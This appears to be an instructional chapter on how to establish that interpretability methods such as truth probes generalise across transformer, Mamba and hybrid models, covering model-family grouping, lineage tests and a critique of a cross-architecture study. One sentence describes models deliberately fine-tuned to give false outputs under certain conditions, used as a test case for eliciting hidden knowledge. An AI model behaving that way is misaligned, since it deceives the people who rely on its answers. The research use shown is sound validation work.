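# Establishing that an interpretability or reasoning method works across model architectures

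## What it means for a method to work across architectures

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Some interpretability methods look for patterns in a network's internal numbers, while others change those numbers and record the effect on the output. Related research develops reasoning methods, which aim to improve a language model's answers by changing how it works through a problem. Researchers in both areas typically build a method on one or two networks and then present it as a method for language models in general. That generalization is a separate empirical claim, and it is ambiguous because "it works on other models" can mean at least four different things.

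An architecture is the computation that a network performs, such as attention or a recurrence, apart from its trained weights. Researchers can't experiment on an architecture directly, only on what Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls model instances. A model instance is a system with a particular architecture, set of starting parameters and training dataset. Trott compares this to cognitive science, where researchers study a sample of people to learn about a population. Interpretability researchers also study samples, but they have trouble saying which population they want to learn about or why they picked these instances from it.

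### The architectures

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. An autoregressive model generates text by adding one token at a time and repeating the computation.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and it keeps one vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token of the text. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens: for a given token it computes a weight for every token up to that point and mixes information from them in those proportions. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector, and this running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,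 give equations for the step from one layer to the next. Leaving normalisation aside, they come to

h′ = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h + Attention(h)).

Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components added to it. This lets researchers ask how much each component contributed, which many methods depend on.

A state-space model, such as the well-known Mamba, has no attention. It stores information about past tokens in a fixed-size state, which it updates at each token by a rule that depends on the input, keeping some information and dropping the rest. Attention can access any earlier token directly, but Mamba can use only what remains in the state. Like a transformer, Mamba has a residual stream, because its layers add their outputs to a running vector. RWKV is a related recurrent network, and hybrid models combine attention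 layers with state-space or other recurrent layers.

Mixture of experts is a different kind of change, one that both transformers and hybrids can have. It replaces the MLP with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues cite models ranging from 8 experts per layer to 256 or more.

### The methods

White-box methods need a model's weights or its activations, the internal numbers it computes on a given input. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property of the input. A steering direction is a vector added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Researchers often compute it as the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a large dictionary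 of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each direction will represent one recognisable concept.

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, experimenters can use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into a run on a different input and checks whether the output changes. Input attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Some versions need gradients from inside the network, while others only require varying the input and observing the output.

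Black-box methods need only a model's inputs and outputs. Many use the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Some also use log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to tokens), which some vendors return for the few most likely tokens. A later section covers what this access allows.

### How narrow the evidence is

Researchers have tried most of these methods on only a few kinds of network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) find that the vast majority of the research they review studies convolutional image models, BERT-like text models or GPT-like text models. BERT and GPT are both transformers, so the two text families share one way of moving information between tokens. Barez and colleagues similarly report in a later survey that the methods they cover were developed and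 evaluated predominantly in autoregressive transformers. The field's main research programmes have aims that don't depend on architecture, but their representative works deal almost entirely with transformers.

Barez and colleagues list steering vectors, knowledge editing, circuit analysis and the tuned lens (a method that decodes a model's provisional prediction at each layer) among the techniques that researchers have adapted to models such as Mamba and RWKV or to vision-language models, "with varying success". In the most direct test, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three transformer techniques to recurrent networks and found most of them effective. This is encouraging but limited evidence for claims about language models in general, and even a long record of success on GPT-like models provides little evidence about other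 architectures.

### Four claims, and a truth probe to tell them apart

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations encode the truth of a statement. She collects simple sentences, half of them true ("The city of Lyon is in France") and half false ("The city of Lyon is in Peru"), runs each through the model and records the residual stream at the last token. She then subtracts the mean vector for the false sentences from the mean for the true ones to get a direction, w. To classify a new statement with activation h, she computes w·h and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. This is a mass-mean probe, one of the simplest linear probes. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used such probes and reported linear directions that separate true from false statements and transfer between datasets, including to negated statements.

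A researcher who writes that her truth probe works on other architectures may mean any of four things. She may mean that the method runs on another model and produces a number. She may mean that the method is valid there, so the number reflects truth rather than something correlated with it. She may mean that the finding recurs, and the other model also has a linear truth direction. Or she may mean that the fitted probe transfers, so the same direction w she computed in the first model separates true statements from false ones in the second.

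Sharkey and colleagues distinguish whether methods transfer from whether conclusions transfer. Running and measuring fall under the first, and recurrence falls under the second. Requiring a fitted direction to carry over is stricter than requiring either kind of transfer, and it deserves its own name because people who build monitoring or steering tools often care about it most.

A method can run on a new architecture without measuring what it measured on the original one. The truth probe runs on Mamba almost unchanged because Mamba has a vector for every token, but that doesn't show that its result means the same thing there. This problem is harder to notice than a method that can't run at all. Methods that read attention weights can't run on pure Mamba, which has none, and white-box methods can't run on models whose weights are unavailable.

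*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tests probes trained on the simplest factual statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes do almost perfectly on statements of that kind, but in layers 4 to 10 they have an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it ranks every false statement above every true one. The problem goes away in the middle layers. A researcher who moved to a new model, picked an early layer and tested only plain sentences would report an almost perfect truth probe. The probe might be closer to a detector of whether "Lyon" and "France" belong together, which agrees with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones.

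A probe might also pick up on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets a baseline for Marks and Tegmark's results by training a classifier on the words of the statements alone and testing it on the same pairs of datasets. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the wording-only classifier scores 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish–English translation. The published probe accuracies are 0.96 for Llama-2-13B and 0.99 for Llama-2-70B, so wording can't explain them. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the wording-only classifier scores 0.00, presumably because a large first number goes with truth in one set and falsehood in the other. On this pair, the probe scores 0.07 in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model. Although the two models come from the same vendor and series, the probe is almost always wrong in the smaller one,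 like the wording-only classifier, and close to chance in the larger one.

A probe that appears to detect truth could instead be tracking how likely the model finds the text, since true sentences tend to be likely ones. Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset tests whether a probe can tell probable from improbable continuations of non-factual text. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) fits mass-mean probes on that dataset in Llama-3.1-8B and tests them on true and false statements. Probes built from MLP centroids, the quantity the paper proposes, generalise better than probes built from ordinary activations, and the paper takes this as confirmation that centroids capture the act of outputting a truthful statement. But if a probe trained only on likelihood can separate true statements from false ones, a good score on those truth datasets doesn't rule out that the probe is measuring likelihood.

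Some measurement failures come from the architecture. Barez and colleagues point out that in a mixture-of-experts model, patching an activation at one layer may change which experts the router selects in later layers. The experimenter still sees an effect on the output, but can no longer easily tell how much of it came from the activation and how much from the rerouting.

The best protection against rival explanations is a test case where the right answer is known and differs from what they predict. Paulo and colleagues included such a case in their work on recurrent networks, where they tried to elicit the underlying knowledge of models fine-tuned to produce false outputs under certain conditions. Because the outputs are deliberately false under those conditions, a method that merely echoes them will give wrong answers.

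A method can work properly in two models and still give different results. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied small language models, with part of its analysis covering fourteen models from six families. It compares a full linear probe, free to use any combination of dimensions, with a single axis computed from pairs of true and false statements. The gap between them widens with the fraction of facts that the model cannot produce. So a researcher who measures both models competently may find that one direction is enough for a model that recalls the relevant facts well, but not for a weaker one. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had earlier found a two-dimensional subspace rather than a single direction, with one dimension for whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

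Other findings look sturdier. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers in all the models and datasets tested. There is also some theoretical reason to expect truth directions in many kinds of model. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so tracking truth helps to predict later tokens. The network first memorised individual facts and, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false linearly. The data and next-token prediction encourage this separation, and both also apply to state-space models such as Mamba. But because the toy model was a transformer, the result is only a reason to look for truth directions in Mamba.

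A negative result is hard to interpret unless the researcher has first settled how to measure the property in question. If the truth probe does badly in Mamba, Mamba may have no linear truth direction, or the researcher may have probed the wrong layer. A more flexible nonlinear classifier can help. If it succeeds where the linear probe fails, the information is present in another form. If it also fails, the result remains ambiguous, because nonlinear probes can do worse than linear ones even when the information is present. *How Context Shapes Truth* found them weaker than logistic regression on the same task.

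Even if two models both have a clean linear truth direction, the w fitted in the first may still be useless in the second. If their residual streams have different widths, the product w·h is undefined. Equal widths don't solve the problem, because the axes of a residual stream are arbitrary. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the network singles them out, and one can rotate the whole space without changing the computation.

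In an idealised case, the second model's activations are those of the first under some rotation R, so h₂ = Rh₁ and the truth direction w becomes Rw. The finding recurs perfectly, since a researcher who refits the probe on the second model will find Rw and get exactly the same accuracy as before. But if she reuses the old w, the probe's output will be noise, because w has no particular relation to Rw. For a random rotation in d dimensions, the cosine between the two is typically around 1/√d in size, which is about 0.016 for a width of 4,096.

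Real pairs of models are messier than this. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns in different internal representations, from strong universality, where the representations themselves converge. The evidence for the strong version is thinner, and recent work has found the similarity measurements behind it fragile. A recurring finding with a tool that needs refitting is therefore the outcome to expect by default. (Whether two models share "the same" mechanism at all is a question for a later section.)

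Establishing the strongest of the four claims doesn't necessarily establish the weaker ones. Suppose two models are fine-tuned from the same base model and their activations have stayed similar. A probe fitted in one may well work almost unchanged in the other. If it was tracking plausibility in the first model, it will also track plausibility in the second, and the successful transfer will make it look more trustworthy than it is.

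### Writing the claim so that it can fail

The claim "the truth probe generalises across architectures" becomes testable only when the author specifies seven things: the method, the measure of success, the population of models, the tasks, the platforms (the hardware, serving software, numerical precision and provider used to run the models), the access needed, and the result that would count as failure. For the truth probe, these might look like this.

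| Element | Truth probe |
|---|---|
| Method | Mass-mean probe on the residual stream at the last token of the statement, refitted in each model; layer chosen by best accuracy on held-out statements of the training kind, affirmative and negated |
| Success measure | Accuracy on topics absent from training, next to the accuracy of a wording-only classifier with the same training and test sets |
| Population of models | Open-weight base language models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, in three classes: dense attention transformers, state-space models, hybrids |
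| Tasks | Short English statements, affirmative and negated, about facts that the model can itself complete correctly; a separate test on likely and unlikely non-factual text |
| Platforms | One serving library at 16-bit precision, with a repeat at 8-bit for one model per class |
| Access needed | Weights, or activations at every layer |
| Counts as failure | In any class, the median model scores below 0.80 on negated statements or less than 0.15 above the wording-only classifier, or the probe separates likely from unlikely text as well as it separates true from false |

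The thresholds are only illustrations. Another author could defend other numbers, provided she fixes them before seeing the results.

The method line includes a rule for choosing the layer because a probe on early layers can score almost perfectly yet fail on negation, and because anyone who tries thirty layers and reports the best will get an inflated score. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* addresses the second problem by testing on held-out statements and comparing the result with a permutation baseline that accounts for the upward bias from searching over layers. The task line restricts the test to facts that the model can produce. Otherwise, a small state-space model's failure to learn where Lyon is would count against the probe.

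The population line is the one authors most often leave blank, and Trott's worry about samples applies fully to it. Here it lists three classes of models, grouped by how they move information between tokens. Models could also be grouped by vendor or shared ancestry, which the next section discusses.

The access line also helps prevent results for one method from being counted as evidence for a similar one. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses P(True), a measure that needs no activations. The researcher shows the model six worked examples, presents a statement and asks whether it is correct (A) or incorrect (B). The score is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), where p is the probability the model gives to each letter. P(True) can run on a closed model if the vendor returns log-probabilities for both letters. It serves much the same purpose as the truth probe, but a good P(True) score on a closed model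 is no evidence that the model has a linear truth direction in its residual stream.

As filled in, the table covers running, measuring and recurrence, but not carry-over of the fitted tool, because the researcher refits the probe in every model. To test carry-over, she would change the method line to "the direction fitted in Llama-3.1-8B, applied to the second model without refitting", or name the map she uses to translate between the two models' spaces and the data she needs to fit it. The failure line would then compare the carried-over direction with a refitted probe. If the direction does much worse than a probe refitted on a few dozen examples from the second model, it has little practical use, even if it beats chance.

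## Deciding which models count as separate families

Suppose the researcher with the truth probe tests it on five open models: Llama-2-70B and Llama-3.1-70B from Meta, Mistral-7B and Miqu-70B from Mistral, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B from Together AI. Grouping them by vendor gives three families. Grouping them by how they move information between tokens gives two, because StripedHyena is a hybrid and the other four are attention transformers. Grouping them by inherited weights also gives three families, but with different members. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found that Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama-2-70B, and that StripedHyena shares some of its weights with Mistral-7B. They found no sign that Llama-3.1-70B inherited weights from Llama-2-70B.

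The number of separate families in a set of models depends on the claim being tested. Two models count as separate for a given claim when they share nothing that could offer another explanation for the result. If they share a parent, a training set or a teacher, that common factor could have produced the result in both, and the second model may add little evidence.

### Five grouping rules

Computational class, the way a network moves information between tokens, matters most for claims about methods, especially methods that rely on attention. Testing such a method on twenty dense attention transformers from twenty companies would not show whether it works on Mamba. Authors often use "architecture" for much smaller differences, such as those between Qwen and Llama, which are both transformers. These differences can still make a method fail, but a study that covers only them has tested just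 one computational class.

Vendor is the easiest grouping to establish, and for many closed models it is the only one available, because their architectures are undisclosed (discussed in a later section). It suits practical claims, such as that a monitoring tool works on products a company might buy from several suppliers. Vendor is also a rough proxy for unpublished training data and methods, but it is a poor proxy for how a model computes, since one vendor can use several architectures. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3 series, for example, includes both ordinary transformers and a Mamba model. A twelve-model study of chain-of-thought faithfulness (also discussed later) reports nine "architectural families", but these are actually vendors.

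Weight lineage groups a model with its fine-tunes, smaller models pruned from it, and merges that reuse its layers. Lineage matters most when someone claims that a tool fitted to one model also works on another, because success on a related model is weak evidence that the tool will work on unrelated ones. It also matters when a finding recurs across models. If ten fine-tunes of one base model all have a linear truth direction, they may all have inherited it from the base.

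Shared training data and teachers matter for claims about what models learn. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's habits of reasoning even though it has none of the teacher's weights. So a researcher who claims that reasoning models in general mark a change of approach with words like "Wait" needs to test models with different teachers. Otherwise, the pattern may be one teacher's habit that several students picked up. Grouping models by training data and teacher is often the hardest grouping to check, because it depends on records that developers keep private.

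Finally, researchers can group models by how similarly they behave. This needs no documentation and can reveal undisclosed relationships between models. But models can behave similarly for many reasons, and grouping them by behaviour is circular when the claim is also about behaviour. For example, a researcher who wants to show that different models make the same mistakes can't count models as different only when their mistakes differ.

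### Measuring relatedness from outputs

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a distance measure from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by choosing some genes and recording how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in each population. PhyloLM treats a model as the population, a short text as the gene, and the model's continuation as the allele. Two models are close if they tend to continue the same texts in the same way.

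Write P₁(a|g) for the proportion of model 1's samples that continue context g with text a. The similarity of two models is

S(P₁, P₂) = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² ),

where each sum runs over all contexts and all continuations. The distance is D = −log S. Similarity is 1, and distance 0, when the two sets of proportions are identical. If the models never produce the same continuation, similarity is 0 and the distance is infinite.

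As an example, we sample each model 32 times on two contexts, "To solve this equation, we" and "The two lines are". Model A continues the first with "need" 24 times and "must" 8 times, and always continues the second with "parallel". Model B splits evenly between "need" and "must" on the first, and between "parallel" and "perpendicular" on the second. The numerator of the similarity S is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1. The squared proportions sum to 1.625 for A and 1 for B, so S = 1/√1.625 ≈ 0.78 and the distance D = −ln S ≈ 0.24. If model C matches B on the first context but always continues the second with "perpendicular", its similarity to A is 0.5/√(1.625 × 1.5) ≈ 0.32, and its distance from A is about 1.14.

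Models can have different tokenizers, so one may produce "parallel" as a single token and another as two. Yax and colleagues therefore compare the first four characters of each continuation, here "para" and "perp". They took their contexts from mathematical text and code, cutting each line off at a random point between its 20th and 100th characters. They wanted contexts on which models sometimes agree, because a context that every model completes identically doesn't help distinguish them. Adding contexts made the results more stable. Taking too few samples made every pair look unrelated, because two models seldom produce the same token on a single try. They settled on 128 contexts and 32 samples per context, or 4,096 short queries per model.

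As a check, Yax and colleagues ran PhyloLM on five descendants of Mistral-7B whose ancestry is public. It recovered the correct family tree, although with code contexts it got only the branches right and misplaced the root. They then applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters, but OPT, Pythia and Falcon models, from three different organisations, were mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models each trained on some version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If that explains the mixing, PhyloLM detected shared data that neither a vendor label nor a comparison of weights would have revealed.

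A small distance between two models doesn't show why they are similar, though. Yax and colleagues also used the distance to predict benchmark scores, and it accounted for about half of the variation between models, even in a family left out of the fitting. This suggests that two models can be close partly because they are about equally capable. Closed models are also harder to compare, because Yax and colleagues could reach 31 of the 45 only through interfaces that appear to add text to the prompt, such as markers for chat messages. Those models were continuing slightly different contexts from the rest, so Yax and colleagues analysed them separately.

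### Measuring relatedness from weights

Output similarity can also be a misleading sign of ancestry. Zhu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B with those of several other models. CodeLlama-7B, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, diverged from it more than Amber did, even though Amber was trained from scratch. The researchers' own tests of ancestry use weights and activations instead.

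The null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent, written H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂. The tests treat only the starting weights as random, so two models whose starting weights were drawn separately satisfy the null hypothesis however they were trained.

The p-value comes from a symmetry of the network. Shuffling the hidden units inside an MLP, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Standard initialisation and training algorithms don't depend on the order of the units, so any shuffled copy of the trained model was just as likely to come out of training as the real one. An unrelated model should therefore resemble the real version no more than it resembles the shuffled copies. But if the second model descends from the first, unit 500 in one will still look like unit 500 in the other, and shuffling will destroy the match.

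The basic test computes a similarity score for the real pair of models, repeats the calculation with many shuffled copies, and ranks the real score among the resulting scores. With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. Zhu and colleagues also devised a quicker version that pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, measures how closely this pairing follows the units' original order, and converts the correlation into a p-value. Combining the p-values from all layers gives much stronger evidence without any shuffling.

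The tests were applied to 21 models that share the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. These make 210 pairs, of which public records show 69 to be related and 141 independent. The quicker tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which started from Llama 2 and was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, so the tests can detect descent even after heavy fine-tuning. For the original Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, the test on weights gave a p-value of 0.60, which is no sign that the second inherited weights from the first, even though Meta made both and named both Llama.

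These tests only work on models of the same shape, and someone who copies a model can defeat them by shuffling its hidden units. Zhu and colleagues' "unconstrained" test deals with both problems. It pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, using two different sets of activations from the same MLP, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling the units rearranges both sets in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether the pairings agree. Nobody has proved that the result is a valid p-value. However, on the 141 independent pairs the values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and they were almost zero for every related pair tested.

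In return, the unconstrained test can compare different architectures and show which parts of two models are related. It identified the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta used to build the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. One of the earlier tests, adapted to compare individual sets of weights, indicated that StripedHyena and Mistral-7B probably share an embedding layer and some attention matrices. Adding StripedHyena to a sample that already contains Mistral-7B therefore adds a new computational class, but not a fully separate lineage.

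Models with independent starting weights can still share training data or a teacher. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if one is distilled from the other's outputs. They also trained two models with the OLMo-7B architecture on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data, and their tests correctly classified the pair as independent. Yet for a claim about what models learn from their data, these two are about as closely related as separately trained models can be. The tests also require access to weights, so they can't be used on closed models. PhyloLM works on some closed models and is sensitive to shared data, but it provides much weaker evidence of descent.

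### How much shared labels predict

Researchers usually rely on labels such as vendor and architecture to tell model families apart, so it matters how well those labels predict behaviour. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure excludes correct answers, many of which two good models will share even if they are unrelated.

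Kim and colleagues used answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard (12,032 multiple-choice questions) and 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard (14,042 questions). When two models on Hugging Face both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HELM the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs, and Kim and colleagues measured how the models' deviations from human ratings correlated with one another.

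They then ran regressions to see which shared features went with shared errors.

| Dataset | Measure | Same company | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 349 models | Agreement when both are wrong | +0.066 | +0.076 |
| HELM, 71 models | Agreement when both are wrong | +0.022 | not included |
| Résumés, 20 models | Correlation of errors in ratings | +0.021 (not significant) | not included |

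With the other features in the regression held fixed, two Hugging Face models with the same architecture label agree on about 7.6 percentage points more of their shared errors. On HELM, however, high accuracy predicts much more agreement than a shared vendor does. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 0.135 more agreement (0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026), about six times the effect of sharing a company. A researcher who picks the best model from each of five vendors will therefore have a less varied sample than one would expect from five vendors.

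The architecture figure needs care. In the paper's list of models, "architecture" is the name of the software class that Hugging Face uses to load the model. Falcon3-10B and DeepSeek LLM 67B both carry Llama's label, although they come from other developers. Many of the models under Qwen's label, meanwhile, are fine-tunes or merges of Qwen models. If the regression uses these labels, as it appears to, then the 0.076 combines the effect of similar computation with that of inherited weights. Nor does it show much about computational class, since the list contains very few models outside the transformers. (The regression also treats 60,726 pairs drawn from 349 models as its observations, and the next section explains how to correct for that kind of overlap.)

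Individual pairs of models can be more revealing than averages. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. This agreement doesn't prove that the models share an origin, but a careful researcher wouldn't count them as separate confirmations of a finding.

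### A worked case: three DeepSeek-R1 distillations

A recent study shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Yauw, Kou and Yang's *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines which tokens in a model's chain of thought matter for its answer. They reasonably object that earlier work stayed within a single architectural family. Their experiments use three models, which they call Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B, and they conclude that they have the first cross-architecture evidence of "a transferable reasoning pattern in LLMs".

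All three models are distillations of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text that R1 produced. How many separate families they represent depends on the rule used to define a family.

| Grouping rule | Count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 3 | Three sets of trained weights |
| Base lineage | 2 | Two models built on Qwen, one on Llama |
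| Vendor | 1 or 2 | DeepSeek released all three, from bases by Alibaba and Meta |
| Teacher | 1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Computational class | 1 | Dense attention transformers |

The count of two base lineages follows the paper's labels. A test on weights might also separate the two Qwen models, since developers often train different sizes from separate starting weights. The two models would still share much of their data and training methods.

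The study combines two measurements. The first identifies tokens that carry unusually high information about the correct answer. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to compare the activation at each token with an activation computed from the correct answer. A token counts as a peak if its score exceeds the upper quartile of scores for that problem by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. The second measurement marks a token as "deep" if the model's provisional prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of its layers. The main claim is that peaks mostly fall on deep tokens.

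The method first has to find peaks. These are the percentages of problems, out of 200 in each domain, in which it found at least one, along with two settings that differed between models.

| Model | Maths | Code | Logic | Commonsense | Kernel bandwidth | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 63.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 50 | 512 |
| Qwen-14B | 35.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 50 | 4,096 |
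| Llama-8B | 96.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 | Median distance, set for each problem | 4,096 |

Qwen-14B has some of the highest rates in the table on logic and commonsense, while the method appears to fail on those tasks for Qwen-7B, which has the same architecture and bandwidth. A reader who saw only the rows for Qwen-7B and Llama-8B might wrongly conclude that the difference on these tasks was between Qwen and Llama.

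The bandwidth explains a good deal of this. HSIC depends on a kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which turns the distance between two activations into a similarity between 0 and 1. The bandwidth σ sets the scale. Two activations 100 units apart have a similarity of 0.14 if σ is 50 and 0.88 if σ is 200, while at σ = 10 the similarity is practically zero. If σ is badly matched to the distances in a model, every pair looks equally similar or equally different and the signal disappears. Yauw and colleagues tried five bandwidths on Qwen-7B. For logic, they found peaks in 41.5% of problems at σ = 10, in none at 25 or 50, and in 60.5% at 200. For commonsense, the rate at 200 was 88%. The zero in the table is therefore a result of measuring Qwen-7B at σ = 50, and it doesn't show that the model lacks such tokens. (Even at σ = 50 the sweep doesn't quite match the main results: it gives 94% for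 code where the table has 79.5%.)

The authors set σ by different rules for the Qwen and Llama models. They kept a fixed value from earlier work for Qwen and computed the median distance for Llama, so a difference between the two may come from the rule. Setting σ separately for each model is defensible, because activations differ in scale between models, but using the median for all three would have done this with a single rule. They also computed HSIC on only the first 512 coordinates of each activation, which they list among their limitations. The axes of a residual stream are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first 512 to hold comparable information in different models.

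The models also had different token limits. Qwen-7B's median output was 449 tokens, close to its limit of 512, so some of its longer chains of thought were probably cut short, although Yauw and colleagues say they chose the limits to avoid this for every model. Truncation can't have severely hurt its maths results, since it answered 79.5% of the maths problems correctly in all three sampled runs. Even so, the limit ruled out finding any peaks beyond token 512 in Qwen-7B, but not in the other models.

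The result about deep tokens holds up better. In the ten combinations of model and domain with enough peaks to analyse, 63% to 94% of peaks were deep tokens, and the average was 82%. On maths, the figure was 84.4% for Qwen-14B and 84.5% for Llama-8B. However, deep tokens make up 46% to 76% of all the tokens these models produce, so a token chosen at random would often be deep too. The pattern is also weaker in Llama-8B on code, where 63% of peaks were deep tokens, compared with 91% and 87% for the Qwen models. The authors flag this as a possible failure to generalise.

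Their other cross-architecture result is less secure. They call a maths problem "genuine" if the model solves it in all three runs and at least one peak recurs every time, and "lucky" if the model solves it at least once but no peak recurs. They report that genuine problems have fewer peaks, with effect sizes of −0.83, −0.93 and −0.66 for the three models. But their appendix gives an effect size of −1 for comparing genuine problems with lucky ones that have no peaks. Genuine problems always have peaks, so a negative sign must mean that genuine problems have more peaks, which contradicts the main text. The definitions also create part of the difference, since a problem without peaks can never be genuine. In Qwen-14B, 99 of the 120 lucky problems had no peaks in any run.

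Yauw and colleagues acknowledge many of the study's limits. They warn that detection rates aren't comparable across the three models because of the bandwidths, and that the study covers only two base families, both within the DeepSeek-R1 distillations. They base their cross-model claims on proportions and effect sizes rather than raw scores, and they report that one of their own measures, the strength of the peaks, doesn't carry over to Llama-8B. Because all three models learned from the same teacher, R1, a difference between the Qwen and Llama models is less likely to come from their reasoning data, which makes the set a sensible choice for testing whether a pattern depends on the base model.

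The three models are a poor choice for testing whether the pattern holds for reasoning models in general, because all were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which could be the source of anything they have in common. The authors suggest that distillation, rather than Qwen or Llama, explains one shared pattern, a peak that often recurs on the opening token of the chain of thought. The link between peaks and deep tokens, whose predictions settle late, could have the same origin. The evidence supports only the claim that answer-relevant tokens tend to be deep tokens in three R1-distilled transformers built on two base families. Ruling out the teacher as the cause would require repeating the measurement on reasoning models that never trained on R1's outputs. Extending the claim to other computational classes would require testing a state-space or hybrid reasoning model, and the study includes neither.

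## Choosing the models and working out what the sample supports

Once a researcher has settled what counts as a separate family, she can choose models for a matched comparison or a found one. In a matched comparison, someone trains several architectures on the same data at the same size, so that little else differs between them. In a found comparison, the researcher takes models that companies have released, which differ in architecture, data, tokenizer and fine-tuning all at once. If the truth probe works on a released Llama and fails on a released Mamba, any of these differences could be the reason. She can attribute the failure to architecture only with a matched comparison. But matched models are usually small and seldom used outside research, so she needs found models to learn whether her method works on the models people run.

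### What a matched comparison matches

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes a carefully matched comparison of a Pythia transformer with 160 million parameters, a Mamba with 130 million and an RWKV with 169 million. All three were trained from scratch on the same web text with the same tokenizer, six times each with different random seeds. The repeats matter because a difference between Mamba and Pythia is evidence of an architectural effect only if it is larger than the differences among the six Mambas. Finding no difference would not show that the architectures are equivalent, which requires a separate kind of test covered in a later section. This much control limited training to about two billion tokens per model.

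Researchers who can't train their own models often use the released Pythia and Mamba series. The two are close to a matched pair because they share the same training data, a public collection of text called the Pile, and come in similar sizes. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares the internal features of a Pythia model and a Mamba model, then repeats nearly the same experiments on an RWKV model trained on the Pile and reaches similar conclusions.

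The match is still imperfect. Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M are closer in size than their names suggest, with about 90 and 85 million parameters outside the token embeddings, but Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Training recipes can also differ, as in the comparisons in *Mamba* (2023), where the Mamba models get an "improved training recipe" that the standard transformer doesn't. Models of equal size can also differ in quality. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) finds that Mamba has the lowest perplexity at every size, meaning it predicts text best. Pythia comes next and RWKV last, except at the smallest size, where those two tie. If a researcher finds a cleaner truth direction in Mamba than in Pythia, the reason may only be that Mamba is the better language model.

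It also matters whether the models get equal data or equal computing power. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters in several designs, including two hybrids. One hybrid alternates attention layers with Mamba layers, and the other runs attention and Mamba side by side within some layers. At the text length they used, the transformer needs about 18% more computation per training sample than Mamba, so with the same total computation, Mamba can be trained on 73 billion tokens instead of 60 billion. The table gives the loss, where lower is better, and the average benchmark accuracy.

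| Design | Loss, equal tokens | Accuracy, equal tokens | Loss, equal compute | Accuracy, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 52.0% | 2.750 | 52.0% |
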